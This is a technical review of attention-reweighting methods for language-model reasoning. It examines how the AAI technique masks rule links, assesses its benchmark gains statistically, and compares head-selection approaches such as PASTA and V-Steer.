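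## How does reweighting put prior knowledge into the model?

AAI gives the selected heads the knowledge that, in logic problems, a rule's name refers only to that rule's content. When the model processes "Rule14", these heads should draw on that rule's content, "Round things are red", and ignore the other rules. Nguyen and colleagues call this human prior knowledge and put it into the attention mask, the matrix $M$ that already stops each token from attending to later text.

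### Why a rule's name needs help

Nguyen and colleagues expect information about a rule to decay in long chains of reasoning, because the rule's name and its content are often far apart. They offer this as a motivation and did not measure the decay.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) gives some independent support for the concern. It examines how nine language models keep track of which items in a prompt belong together. The models rely partly on an item's position in the order, which works well near the beginning and the end but becomes unreliable in the middle. In a puzzle with twenty rules, most rules are in the middle. The models also use two other mechanisms that give a sharper signal, so they can still retrieve these rules, though less easily.

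AAI intervenes in both copy and anchor heads because neither kind links a mention of a rule to the rule's content by itself. At a later mention of "Rule14", an anchor head attends to that same mention, which doesn't help much. A copy head attends to the earlier "Rule14", the tag in the list of rules. This doesn't help much either, because the model processed the tag before "Round things are red", so the tag's vector cannot contain the rule's content.

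These heads may not be the right ones to redirect. A head that has learned to attend from each token to itself has also learned what to extract from that token, and later layers have learned to use the result. If AAI makes the head attend to a rule instead, those layers may have little use for what it extracts. Heads that already carry rule content to rule names would avoid this problem, but selecting heads by diagonal score does not find them.

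### Earlier masks in trained models

Researchers were building knowledge about language into attention, mostly in translation models, well before anyone steered chatbots this way. In *Modeling Localness for Self-Attention Networks*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2018) designed a model to make each word attend more to a small region of the sentence. For every query word, the model predicted the region's centre and width, then subtracted a penalty from the attention scores that grew with the squared distance from the centre. On Chinese-to-English translation, this method raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 24.13 to 24.77. In their tests, the method worked best in the lowest three of the encoder's six layers.

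Prior knowledge can also come from grammar. In *Enhancing Machine Translation with Dependency-Aware Self-Attention*, Bugliarello and Okazaki (2019) used a parser to find each word's grammatical parent. For example, the parent of the subject "monkey" is the verb "eats". In the first layer only, they multiplied each word's attention scores by a bell curve centred on its parent, and gained up to 0.9 BLEU on most tasks.

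Nguyen and colleagues also list *Tree Transformer* (Wang, Lee and Chen, 2019) among the translation work, although that model learned to fill in missing words and recover sentence structure without a parser. It multiplied attention weights, after softmax, by an estimate of how likely two words were to belong to the same phrase.

All three groups trained their models with the constraint in place, so the queries, keys and values could adapt to it. AAI changes a model that is already trained and cannot adapt, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it much harder to design a mask.

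### Two sets of pairs and two masks

The method sorts certain pairs of tokens into two sets. $\mathcal{D}^{\text{Ref}}$ contains the pairs that connect a rule identifier with the tokens of its own rule, and $\mathcal{D}^{\text{NoRef}}$ contains the pairs that connect it with tokens in other rules. Each set has its own mask. In each head, $M^{\text{Ref}}$ adds the same amount to the score of every pair in $\mathcal{D}^{\text{Ref}}$:

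$$\text{boost} = c \times \mathrm{median}(S) + b$$

$M^{\text{NoRef}}$ adds $-\infty$ to the score of every pair in $\mathcal{D}^{\text{NoRef}}$. Both masks are 0 everywhere else.

The selected heads then use the sum of these masks and the ordinary causal mask:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(S + M^{\text{Causal}} + M^{\text{Ref}} + M^{\text{NoRef}})$$

A score of $-\infty$ before softmax becomes a weight of zero, so identifiers in these heads do not attend to other rules. Pairs in neither set keep their original scores, so an identifier can still attend to itself, the question and the reasoning so far.

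The term $c \times \mathrm{median}(S) + b$ sets the strength of the links to the identifier's own rule. $\mathrm{median}(S)$ is the middle value of all the head's attention scores, so each head has its own. Nguyen and colleagues introduced it because the range of values differs between heads, so the same fixed boost could be negligible in one head and overwhelming in another. The coefficient $c$ scales the median, and the bias $b$ adds the same constant in every head. By default, $c = 1$ and $b = 0$, so AAI adds the median to the chosen scores.

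An implementation also has to handle repeated rule numbers. The ProofWriter prompt contains two solved problems before the new one, and each has its own Rule14. In one it reads "If something visits the tiger then it is nice", and in the other "If something likes the squirrel then the squirrel likes the rabbit". The code therefore has to match identifiers with rules within each problem, because matching by name alone would link "Rule14" to three unrelated rules. The paper does not describe this step.

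Blocking other rules completely relies on the strong assumption that each rule makes sense alone. This holds in ProofWriter, but in LogicalDeduction the numbered statements include general information, such as a list of the seven birds on a branch, that later statements depend on. The mask prevents information in the list from reaching the identifiers of those later statements, at least in the selected heads.

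### One row, before and after

Suppose the text is "Gary is round", followed by a mention of Rule14. The row below is the attention map's row for that mention, shortened to five key tokens with invented scores. The head's median score is 1.5.

| Key token | Score | Weight before | Other rules blocked | Blocked, and 1.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nice", in Rule13 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| "round", in Rule14 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
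| "red", in Rule14 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| "Gary", in the reasoning | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| "Rule14", the mention itself | 3.0 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Before the intervention, this head behaves roughly like an anchor head. Over half its attention stays on the mention itself, and Rule13 gets more than Rule14. Blocking the other rules removes "nice" and divides its weight among the remaining tokens in proportion to the attention they already had, so most of it goes to the mention itself.

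Adding the median makes a larger difference. An extra 1.5 on a score multiplies the weight by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, before renormalising. Renormalising reduces this increase, so the final weight on "round" is 3.4 times its starting value. The share of attention on Rule14's content rises from about a seventh to a half.

### When the median is negative

The median score can be negative, and the default mask then weakens the link it is meant to strengthen. If this head's median were −1.5, the defaults would multiply the linked weights by $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22, before renormalising. "Round" and "red" would fall to 0.02 each, and the mention itself would rise to 0.78.

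A head's median score can become negative without changing its attention map. Subtracting 3 from every score of the head in the example leaves all the attention weights the same, because softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row. But the median drops from 1.5 to −1.5, so AAI now does the opposite of what it did. The median therefore measures the overall level of a head's scores, which has no effect on attention, whereas the researchers used it because heads differ in the range of their scores. The standard deviation would fit that reason better. It does not change when all scores move together, and it is never negative.

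The printed formula strengthens the links only if $c \times \mathrm{median}(S) + b$ is positive, which with the defaults means a positive median. Nguyen and colleagues write that larger values of $c$ strengthen the links, which assumes a positive median, but they do not report any medians.

Work on other models gives some reason for doubt. In *KeyDiff*, Park, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied which stored keys a model can discard to save memory. Their theoretical analysis assumes, with empirical support, that a query and the average key point in opposing directions, while a key that receives a lot of attention points toward the query. A query's score with the average key equals its average score across the keys, so under this assumption most heads would have a negative mean score. This concerns the mean, but the median should be lower still if a few tokens have high scores and the rest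 have low ones. They worked mainly with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which AAI's experiments did not include.

The sign would be easy to check in the models AAI used. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) plots the cosine similarity between queries and keys in Qwen3-8B, comparing 256 queries with 7,935 earlier keys in one head from each of four layers. A cosine has the same sign as its score, so the same measurement in the heads AAI selects would show how many have a negative median.

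The code matters as well, because "the median of $S$" could mean several things. The paper defines $S$ before the causal mask, so almost half its entries are scores between a token and later text. The model never uses these scores, so training doesn't directly constrain their range. Leaving them out would be sensible, but applying the mask and then taking the median of the whole matrix would give a value close to the lowest remaining score. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mask turns 499,500 of the million entries into $-\infty$, so the median would be about the 500th lowest of the 500,500 remaining scores. The released code might also take an absolute value that the formula omits.

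AAI could still be useful with a negative median, because the mask on other rules works regardless of the sign. An identifier therefore always gets more from its own rule than from the others. Its own rule can also gain attention overall if the other rules previously held enough of it. With a median of −1.5, the other rules would need to have held at least 78% of the attention that was not already on the identifier's own rule. That is unlikely in an anchor head, where most attention stays on the token itself.

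Bugliarello and Okazaki's translation method has the same weakness in principle. Multiplying negative scores by a bell curve centered on the grammatical parent leaves them negative near the parent and brings them close to zero far away, which moves attention away from the parent. But their model could learn during training to give parents positive scores. AAI works on a finished model, so it must use whatever sign the median already has.

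Nguyen and colleagues also tried setting $c$ to 0 and using only the constant $b$. Larger constants tended to reduce accuracy, particularly on ProofWriter, so a stronger link is not always better, even when the sign is certain. Setting both parameters to 0 would leave only the block on other rules, a useful comparison for measuring how much each mask contributes.

### What the masks can reach during prefill

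AAI applies its masks only during prefill, while the model reads the prompt. This limits the masks much more than it might seem, because of where identifiers appear in the prompt.

In the list of rules, each identifier comes immediately before its rule, as in "(Rule14): Round things are red", so the causal mask prevents the identifier from attending to the rule. The pair of identifier and rule is in $\mathcal{D}^{\text{Ref}}$, but its score is already $-\infty$, and adding a finite number doesn't change it. Reweighting can therefore link an identifier to its own rule only where the identifier is mentioned again later.

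The prompt contains no later mentions for the new problem, because it only lists the rules, asks the question and ends with a cue for the answer. The mentions that matter most, such as the "Rule14" that leads to "Gary is red", are in the solution the model writes afterwards, when AAI is no longer active. The only later mentions in the prompt are therefore in the solved problems. The ProofWriter prompt has eleven later mentions, six in one solution and five in the other.

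| Where the identifier stands | Link to its own rule | Block on other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list of a solved problem | No effect, the rule comes later | Works on earlier rules |
| Solution of a solved problem | Works | Works |
| Rule list of the new problem | No effect, the rule comes later | Works on earlier rules |
| Solution the model writes | Not applied | Not applied |

This analysis assumes that the identifier is the query token, as the paper's aim of getting rule content into the identifier's representation suggests. If the code works this way, AAI makes the solved problems clearer demonstrations of what a rule number means, and the model may then follow them more accurately. It also keeps earlier rules out of the representations of the identifiers in the new problem's rule list, but it does not directly connect any rule in that list with its name.

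All 600 ProofWriter puzzles share the same solved problems, so AAI would mostly amount to a single fixed edit of those problems' stored keys and values. The edit could differ slightly between puzzles because the median, and possibly the selection of heads, depends on the whole prompt.

GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, is an even clearer case. The model has to divide the new problem into numbered rules itself, so during prefill neither mask has any rules to act on in that problem. Nguyen and colleagues still report small improvements, which must come from the solved examples if they are more than noise.

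In that case, errors in the examples matter more. One solved problem in the published ProntoQA prompt cites Rule17 for "Stella is a yumpus", but Rule17 is "Each jompus is a wumpus", and the fact about Stella is Rule18. A correct implementation of AAI would strengthen the link from this citation to the wrong rule.

### Links in the other direction

The analysis changes if the pairs also run from a rule's content back to its identifier. The words "Round things are red" come after "Rule14", so they can attend to it during prefill, in both the new problem and the solved ones. AAI would then help label each rule's words with the rule's name. The definition of $\mathcal{D}^{\text{Ref}}$ mentions only pairs "connecting" an identifier to its rule, which leaves this possibility open, but the code would show whether the pairs run in both directions.

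Linking a rule's content to its identifier would probably be more useful than linking the identifier to the content. After writing "Gary is round", a model needs to find a rule about round things and produce its name. It needs the opposite link only after it has written "Rule14" and has to work out what follows.

The researchers' later work on reasoning circuits suggests that choosing the rule is the harder part. On synthetic problems with letters as premises, Nguyen and colleagues measured the probability four models gave each token of a correct solution. The models were least certain when selecting a premise, deciding whether to add another, or selecting a rule, and they gave most other tokens high probabilities. Strengthening the link from a chosen identifier to its content would therefore help mainly with a step that is already fairly easy for these models.

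The same study found that the model chooses a rule at the token just before the identifier. AAI's masks do not apply to this token because it isn't part of a rule identifier and because the model generates it after prefill. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the activity of a single head at this token recovered more than 30% of the effect on rule selection, on average.

But some of the necessary work happens in prefill. Nguyen and colleagues found that the heads that read facts and rules from the problem are in earlier layers than the heads that make the decisions. They think the early heads write this information into the residual stream, where later heads retrieve it. Reweighting could improve what the early heads write, particularly if it attached names to rules. The benefit may be limited, because many heads seem to share the reading and carry overlapping information. When the researchers disrupted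 the most important heads, others largely compensated.

Extending AAI to generation would test its original motivation more directly. Each time the model wrote "Rule14", the program would raise the scores of that rule's words in the new problem and block the other rules. But many models split a number into separate digits. "Rule1" could be complete or the start of "Rule14", so the program could apply the correct mask only once the number was complete. In prefill, all the numbers are already there, which may be part of why the researchers found prefill intervention simpler to implement.

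## How much did it improve reasoning, and did the choice of heads matter?

AAI raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance, but accuracy rose in 23 of 27 comparisons, so the average improvement is probably real. The evidence that copy and anchor heads are the right ones to reweight is much weaker, because reweighting aggregation heads, or every head, also helped the largest models.

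### Models, problems and prompts

Nguyen and colleagues tested AAI on 600 problems from ProofWriter, 500 from ProntoQA, 300 from LogicalDeduction, 204 from FOLIO and 1,319 from GSM8k. Their main comparison used three open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2 32B, and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. They also ran Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters to see whether the effect depends on size.

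All the models used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. A model should therefore give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, so any difference between runs with and without AAI comes from the intervention.

The models worked with two prompt formats. One is the Symbolic-Aided CoT format of the Gary example. The other, Compact Symbolic-Aided CoT, is new in the AAI paper and leaves out the knowledge base. In a solved ProntoQA problem about a character called Max, the same step looks like this in the two formats:

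```
Standard:  F(KB['yumpus'], Rule4) => 'Max is dumpus'
Compact:   F(Rule18, Rule4, Output1='Max is dumpus')
```

Unlike the standard format, which spells out the premise, the compact format gives only its number, so the model has to match Rule18 to "Max is a yumpus". The compact solutions also skip steps. One applies a rule about things that are nice and see the tiger, without first establishing that anything sees the tiger.

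### Gains by model and dataset

The table shows accuracy in percent without and with AAI, using the same prompt. The figure in brackets is the change in the number of correct answers, calculated from the percentages and the size of each test set.

| Model and prompt | ProofWriter | ProntoQA | LogicalDeduction | FOLIO | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, standard | 79.67 → 82.50 (+17) | 99.20 → 99.40 (+1) | 88.00 → 89.67 (+5) | 69.61 → 71.09 (+3) | – |
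| Qwen3-32B, compact | 74.00 → 74.83 (+5) | 91.20 → 95.20 (+20) | 74.67 → 75.33 (+2) | 70.59 → 75.00 (+9) | 91.81 → 92.27 (+6) |
| OLMo-2 32B, standard | 65.00 → 67.50 (+15) | 92.60 → 93.00 (+2) | 51.33 → 54.33 (+9) | 64.22 → 64.22 (0) | – |
| OLMo-2 32B, compact | 55.17 → 56.00 (+5) | 73.60 → 72.80 (−4) | 45.00 → 46.00 (+3) | 52.94 → 53.92 (+2) | 82.94 → 83.02 (+1) |
| Phi-4, standard | 76.33 → 76.33 (0) | 99.40 → 99.00 (−2) | 91.67 → 92.33 (+2) | 70.59 → 72.06 (+3) | – |
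| Phi-4, compact | 66.00 → 67.00 (+6) | 97.00 → 97.80 (+4) | 79.33 → 80.00 (+2) | 64.21 → 64.71 (+1) | 87.41 → 87.57 (+2) |

Qwen3-32B benefited most from AAI, which cut its ProofWriter errors from 122 to 105 with the standard prompt. In the researchers' earlier experiments with the same prompt, the unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 78.67% on ProofWriter, so AAI improved the 32B model's score more than the fourfold increase in size did, although size made far more difference than AAI on LogicalDeduction.

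Phi-4 benefited least. Over all 4,527 attempts per model, AAI added 18 correct answers for Phi-4, compared with 33 for OLMo-2 and 68 for Qwen3-32B. With the standard prompt, Phi-4's ProofWriter accuracy did not change and it solved two fewer ProntoQA problems. The largest drop was for OLMo-2, which solved four fewer ProntoQA problems (0.8 points) with the compact prompt.

These gains are small compared with the effect of the prompt format. Qwen3-32B with the compact prompt and AAI scored 75.33% on LogicalDeduction, below the 88.00% it scored with the standard prompt and no intervention. The compact format lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases with results for both formats.

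On the four datasets with both prompt formats, AAI added 55 correct answers with the compact prompt and 55 with the standard one. If AAI works by strengthening the link between a rule's number and its content, it should have helped more with the compact prompt, which relies more heavily on numbers and leaves more errors to correct.

Across the three models, AAI gained one answer with ProntoQA's standard prompt and 20 with the compact prompt. Qwen3-32B accounts for the whole difference, and with the standard prompt it had only four errors left to correct, which could explain the smaller gain. The difference would also fit the worry that AAI strengthens wrong links as well as right ones, because the standard prompt cites the wrong rule number for "Stella is a yumpus" and the compact prompt cites the right one.

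With AAI, Qwen3-32B matched SymbCoT's 82.50% accuracy on ProofWriter. SymbCoT is a framework in which GPT-4 translates, plans, solves and verifies in separate steps. SymbCoT scored higher than Qwen3-32B with AAI on LogicalDeduction, at 93.00%, and much higher on FOLIO, at 83.33%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Qwen3-32B was already within three points of SymbCoT on ProofWriter before AAI.

In the Qwen3 series, the gains on ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction grew with model size and were largest at 32B. On ProntoQA, the gains were clearer at 8B and 14B because the 32B model was already almost perfect.

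### Could the gains be chance?

Nguyen and colleagues report one accuracy per condition, without error margins, repeated runs or significance tests. Repeating a greedy run would be pointless, but accuracy could still differ on another sample of 600 puzzles. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error for 600 puzzles is about 3.2 points either way, which is larger than the 2.83 points that AAI added for Qwen3-32B.

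That margin is too pessimistic for a comparison, though, because the model attempted the same puzzles with and without AAI. What matters is how many wrong answers AAI fixed and how many right answers it broke. If AAI had no real effect, each changed answer would be like a coin toss. A net gain of 17 could arise in many ways, and they differ greatly as evidence:

| Fixed | Broken | Chance of a gap this large in either direction |
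|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | below 0.01% |
| 27 | 10 | 0.8% |
| 42 | 25 | 5% |
| 57 | 40 | 10% |

The gain is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level if AAI changed the correctness of no more than about 65 puzzles. The paper gives only accuracies, so the actual number is unknown. The coin toss probably overstates the chance that noise would produce a gain. Qwen3-32B had 478 right answers and only 122 wrong ones, so a random disturbance would be more likely to lower the score than raise it.

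The gain of five problems on LogicalDeduction cannot be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even if AAI turned no correct answers into wrong ones, five changed answers would all change in the same direction by chance 6.25% of the time. The same limit applies to 20 of the 27 comparisons, whose net change is five problems or fewer.

The results are more convincing taken together. Scores rose in 23 of the 27 comparisons, fell in two and did not change in two. These comparisons are not independent, because the same problems recur with each model and prompt. Adding the two prompts together leaves 15 combinations of model and dataset, and scores rose in 14 of them. Fifteen coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a thousand tries, but the 15 results are still not fully independent because the three models were tested on the same problems.

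The researchers may also have tuned the method on the problems they report. They identified the head patterns in a Qwen3 model working on ProofWriter, and their study of AAI's settings used Qwen3-32B and Phi-4 on ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction. If that study influenced the default settings, the gains for those two models on those two benchmarks are somewhat inflated. OLMo-2 was used in neither step, so its gain of 33 correct answers, or 0.7 points, is less likely to be inflated. On balance, AAI probably helps, but by an amount that would rarely matter in practice.

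### A corrected proof

One of the ProofWriter puzzles that AAI corrected asks whether Harry is nice. These are the rules the proof needs, slightly reworded:

- Rule6: Harry is kind.
- Rule7: Harry is smart.
- Rule8: Kind, big people are nice.
- Rule12: Quiet people are big.
- Rule16: Smart people are quiet.

With AAI, the model started from the two facts about Harry. It used Rule16 to conclude that he is quiet and Rule12 to conclude that he is big. Then it applied Rule8 to "Harry is kind" and "Harry is big", concluded that he is nice, and answered True.

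Several other rules in the puzzle look relevant but aren't. Rule14 makes nice, quiet people cold, so niceness is a condition rather than a conclusion. Rule9 connects being quiet and big with being smart, but only for Gary. To avoid these rules, the model has to keep track of what each number stands for, and AAI should help with this.

Nguyen and colleagues report that AAI's improvements typically came from correcting which rule the model chose or how it applied the rule. They illustrate this with three corrected problems, two from ProofWriter and one from ProntoQA. They show no problems that a model got right without AAI but wrong with it, although this happened to OLMo-2 on at least four ProntoQA problems.

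Phi-4 hardly improved on ProofWriter. The researchers again blame wrong rule selection, and also a mismatch between the question and the known premises in the final answer. So AAI sometimes fixes rule selection but leaves many rule-selection errors uncorrected. That is roughly what one would expect, since linking a rule's number to its content helps mainly after the model has chosen the rule.

The paper also plots the model's internal state at the last token of each ProofWriter prompt, just before the answer begins. The plots use t-SNE, a method that maps long vectors to points on a plane. The researchers see tighter and more distinct clusters with AAI than without it, and cite the wider range of values on the axes. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together and distorts other distances, so neither the spread of the axes nor the density of a cluster is comparable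 between two plots.

### Changing the settings

Nguyen and colleagues varied four settings in turn: the threshold that makes a cell active, the diagonal score a head needs, the coefficient $c$ on the median, and the constant $b$. On LogicalDeduction, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4 consistently scored above their baselines. On ProofWriter, Phi-4 stayed close to its baseline whatever the settings.

The clearest harm came from large constants with $c$ set to 0, especially on ProofWriter. In the earlier example with Rule13 and Rule14, adding 1.5 to the linked scores gave Rule14's content half of the head's attention. Adding 5 would give it 97% and leave only 3% for the mention itself and the reasoning so far, so the head would carry almost nothing except the rule's words.

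The harm from large constants shows that the masks can strongly affect the model, so AAI's small gains do not imply that the intervention acts only on unimportant parts of it. The harm does not show that the median is a better choice than a constant, because a fair comparison would use a constant about as large as the typical median.

The researchers present robustness to the diagonal cut-off as a strength, and it is one for someone who wants to use AAI. But moving the cut-off changes which heads AAI reweights, so if accuracy stays about the same, it cannot matter very much exactly which heads are in the set. At a cut-off of zero, almost every head would qualify, so reweighting all heads is close to the result of lowering the cut-off all the way.

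### Copy and anchor heads against the alternatives

To test directly whether the choice of heads mattered, the researchers applied the same reweighting to three sets of heads on ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction, where scores were not yet close to 100%.

| Version | Heads it reweights | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Main AAI | Copy and anchor heads, by diagonal score | 7–20% |
| Aggregation variant | Aggregation heads, by vertical score | 30–40% |
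| No selection | Every head | 100% |

All three versions beat the unmodified model with Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 32B. The two broader versions produced noticeable gains with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The main version improved results most consistently across models and datasets, which is why the researchers prefer it.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to both the role and the number of heads changed. They think copy and anchor heads store information, which makes them the natural place to redirect references from one piece of text to another. The broader versions change a large share of the aggregation heads, so they are more likely to disturb the model while it writes its answer. This disturbance sometimes helps, as it did in the 8B and 14B models, but it carries a higher risk of making the model worse overall.

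The results for the 32B models are hard to reconcile with a special role for copy and anchor heads. The aggregation variant and the main version have no heads in common, yet both improved accuracy, so any benefit from the masks can also come from heads that AAI does not class as copy or anchor. This holds even if the code contains the exchanged formulas, because the diagonal cut-off that separates the two sets stays the same. The researchers take the 32B results as support for the reweighting, which is a fair reading, but the results do not support the selection of copy and anchor heads.

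The remaining argument for copy and anchor heads is consistency, and it rests on small differences. One LogicalDeduction problem changes the score by a third of a point. If two versions of AAI differed on 10% of problems, with one right and the other wrong, researchers would need nearly 8,000 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference between them. ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction together supplied 900. ProofWriter's puzzles are synthetic, so a larger test set would be easy to produce.

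### Role and number change together

The three sets of heads differ in size as well as role, so even if the main version clearly did best, that would not show that role matters. The copy and anchor heads are the smallest set, and perhaps any set that small would do as well because it disturbs the model less.

| | About 15% of heads | About 35% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| High diagonal score | Tested | Not tested |
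| High vertical score | Not tested | Tested |
| Random heads | Not tested | Not tested |

The table is missing the comparisons that would distinguish between the two explanations. Nguyen and colleagues did not test any random set of heads, or test copy and anchor heads separately.

Changing the number of heads also changes the overall strength of the intervention. At the default setting, reweighting every head alters five to fourteen times as many heads as the main version does. A fairer test of whether the number of heads matters would lower the boost as the set grows and tune it for each set size. With a smaller boost, the all-heads version might be just as consistent as the main one.

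The later study *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) does compare removing the heads that matter for each reasoning decision with removing random heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares everyday reasoning in people and language models, has a design that would suit AAI even better. It ranks heads separately by their sensitivity to a problem's content and to its abstract form, then switches off the top $k$ heads from each ranking, for every $k$ from zero to half of all heads. For each $k$, it also switches off $k$ random heads from outside both groups, and repeats the draw five times.

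For AAI, the experiment would rank heads by diagonal score and by vertical score, then reweight them instead of switching them off. If the heads' role matters, those with high diagonal scores should outperform random sets of the same size. The curves for the diagonal, vertical and random sets should look alike if only the number of heads matters, with results becoming less reliable as $k$ grows.

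The random heads should come from the same layers as the selected heads, in the same proportions. Otherwise the two sets would differ in depth as well as role, because heads in the lowest layers tend to have high diagonal scores. Depth matters because a change made in a low layer during prefill passes through many more layers than one made near the top.

Five random sets of heads would also be too few for a firm conclusion. If the selected heads were no better than random ones, they would still beat all five sets one time in six. With 19 sets, that chance falls to one in 20.

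A further control would keep the selected heads but scramble the links, so that the mask connects each rule's number to the content of a different rule. If accuracy still rose, the gain could not come from the knowledge AAI is supposed to supply. A fall in accuracy would greatly strengthen the case that this knowledge helps, whichever heads use it best.

Researchers could also learn more from their existing runs by counting fixed and broken answers separately. One version might fix 12 answers and break 2, while another might fix 30 and break 20. Both would gain 10 correct answers, so they would look equal in the accuracy table. If the researchers' explanation is right, the broader versions should look like the second case, with more answers fixed and more broken.

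## What other ways are there to choose heads?

AAI selects heads by the shape of their attention maps, without checking whether those heads affect the model's answers. Other methods test this by steering heads one at a time, calculating what each head adds to the next token, or removing heads and measuring how the model's confidence changes. Another method uses only attention, like AAI, but gives priority to heads that already attend to the relevant text. All these alternatives need either more computation than AAI or more information about the task.

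### Steering one head at a time

PASTA, the earliest of these methods, lets a user highlight part of a prompt. In each selected head, it scales down the attention weights of all other tokens:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{1}{C_i} \times \begin{cases} A_{ij} & \text{if the user highlighted token } j \\ 0.01\,A_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $C_i$ normalizes row $i$ to sum to one. If the highlighted tokens received 10% of a query token's attention before, they receive 92% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues advise against replacing 0.01 with 0, because the selected heads would then give no attention to the rest of the prompt. AAI does use 0, but only for links to other rules.

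To find out which heads to steer, Zhang and colleagues tried them all on four tasks:

- **JSON formatting:** the model reads a short biography and gives the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. The user highlights the instruction.
- **Pronoun changing:** the model replaces "he" and "she" with "they". The user again highlights the instruction.
- **Bias in Bios:** the model names a person's occupation. The user highlights the first sentence of the biography, which mentions it.
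- **CounterFact:** the prompt gives an old fact and a new one that replaces it, and the model should use the new one. The user highlights the new fact.

The procedure, which they call model profiling, has four steps:

1. Take 1,000 labelled examples of one task.
2. Steer a single head, leave the others alone, and measure how well the model does. Repeat this for every head.
3. Rank the heads by these results and keep the top $k$.
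4. Do the same for the other tasks, then steer only the heads that are on every list.

LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so profiling it on four tasks with 1,000 examples each takes about 4.1 million answers. This only has to be done once for each model, and smaller samples may be enough. When 200 examples were used instead, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at giving the right occupation in JSON fell from 86.8% to 84.2%.

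Profiling assumes that heads which help individually also help together. If several heads do the same job, steering one of them may change nothing, in which case all of them will rank low. Two heads that each help alone may also overshoot when PASTA steers both. A top-$k$ list also doesn't require a head to improve performance by any minimum amount. With $k = 500$, the list for each task includes almost half of LLaMA-7B's heads, some of which may reduce performance on the task.

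The results were still impressive. These are average scores over the four tasks:

| Method | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 67.29 | 44.96 |
| Few-shot prompt with three examples | 73.45 | 59.65 |
| PASTA, profiled on the other three tasks | 85.89 | 77.80 |
| PASTA, profiled on all four tasks | 95.46 | 85.22 |

The paper's headline result, a 22-point gain over few-shot prompting for LLaMA-7B, comes from comparing a prompt containing three examples with PASTA using 1,000 labelled examples per task to rank the heads. Profiling on the other three tasks gave a gain of 12 points, which is a better guide to how PASTA would do on a new task. In that setting, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON more often than without steering (88% against 60%) but gave the right occupation less often (49% against 55%).

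The highlights also help the model a lot. In CounterFact, for example, the highlighted text contains the answer. AAI's masks show which rule each number refers to, but not which rule to use next, so a much smaller gain is unsurprising.

### One set of heads or one per task

Zhang and colleagues compared their default, the intersection of the four lists, with two alternatives. The task-specific set contains the best heads for the task at hand, and the union contains every head near the top for at least one task.

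| Heads steered | LLaMA-7B average | GPT-J average | GPT-J, valid JSON | GPT-J, right occupation in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 96.57 | 93.29 | 85.71 | 79.39 |
| Union | 92.22 | 88.21 | 72.61 | 64.89 |
| Intersection | 95.46 | 85.22 | 91.50 | 18.63 |

Task-specific heads had the best average for both models, but each task needs its own set. The intersection came close for LLaMA-7B but did worst for GPT-J.

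GPT-J's poor average with the intersection comes from one score, the share of right occupations, which fell from 25.1% without steering to 18.6%. The model still produced valid JSON 91.5% of the time, more often than with the other sets. It apparently followed the formatting instruction so closely that it made too little use of the biography. Over the other three tasks, the intersection averages 95.3 and the union 94.7. The failure also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the instruction and put it before the biography, PASTA raised the share of right occupations from 50.3% to 68.1%.

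The sizes of the sets suggest another reason for the difference between the models. If the four rankings were unrelated, about 24 heads would still be on all four lists by chance for LLaMA-7B with $k = 400$. Zhang and colleagues found 53, so the tasks seem to share useful heads.

GPT-J has only 448 heads, and for JSON formatting the researchers used $k = 350$, which keeps more than three quarters of them for each task. About 167 heads would be on all four lists by chance, and 153 were. At this setting, the intersection did little more than leave out each task's worst heads, and PASTA steered about a third of the model's heads.

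Selected heads can partly carry over to a related model. Zhang and colleagues steered Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, with the heads they had found for LLaMA-7B. The intersection lowered Vicuna's share of correct occupations in JSON from 61.8% to 56.0%, but the heads specific to that task raised it to 86.5%. Profiling Vicuna itself on just 200 examples raised it further, to 94.6%, though the researchers conclude that an instruction-trained model does not need to be profiled again.

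### Heads that carry the wrong instruction

V-Steer needs no profiling because it chooses heads separately for each prompt. It deals with prompts with two conflicting instructions. For example, an application's developer may tell the model to answer in English, and a user may then ask for French. The model should follow the developer, but often doesn't. Zeng and colleagues look for heads that favour the user's instruction.

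They use a technique called direct logit attribution. A logit is the raw number a model gives each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. Since each head adds its output to the residual stream, and the model computes the logits from the final stream, one can calculate how much each head adds directly to a given token's logit. A head's output is itself a sum over earlier tokens, so the calculation can go one step further. Through one head, the token at position $t$ contributes

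$$c_t = A_{Tt}\,(W_O v_t \cdot u_y)$$

where $T$ is the last token of the prompt, $v_t$ is the value vector at position $t$, and $W_O$ is the matrix that writes the head's output into the stream. The vector $u_y$ belongs to the possible next token $y$. A token therefore contributes a lot if the head attends to it strongly and its value vector favours $y$.

V-Steer then works as follows:

1. Run prefill once and find the most likely first token of the answer. This token is $y$.
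2. In each head, add up the contributions of the developer's instruction, and separately those of the user's instruction.
3. Select the head if the user's total is larger by more than a small margin.
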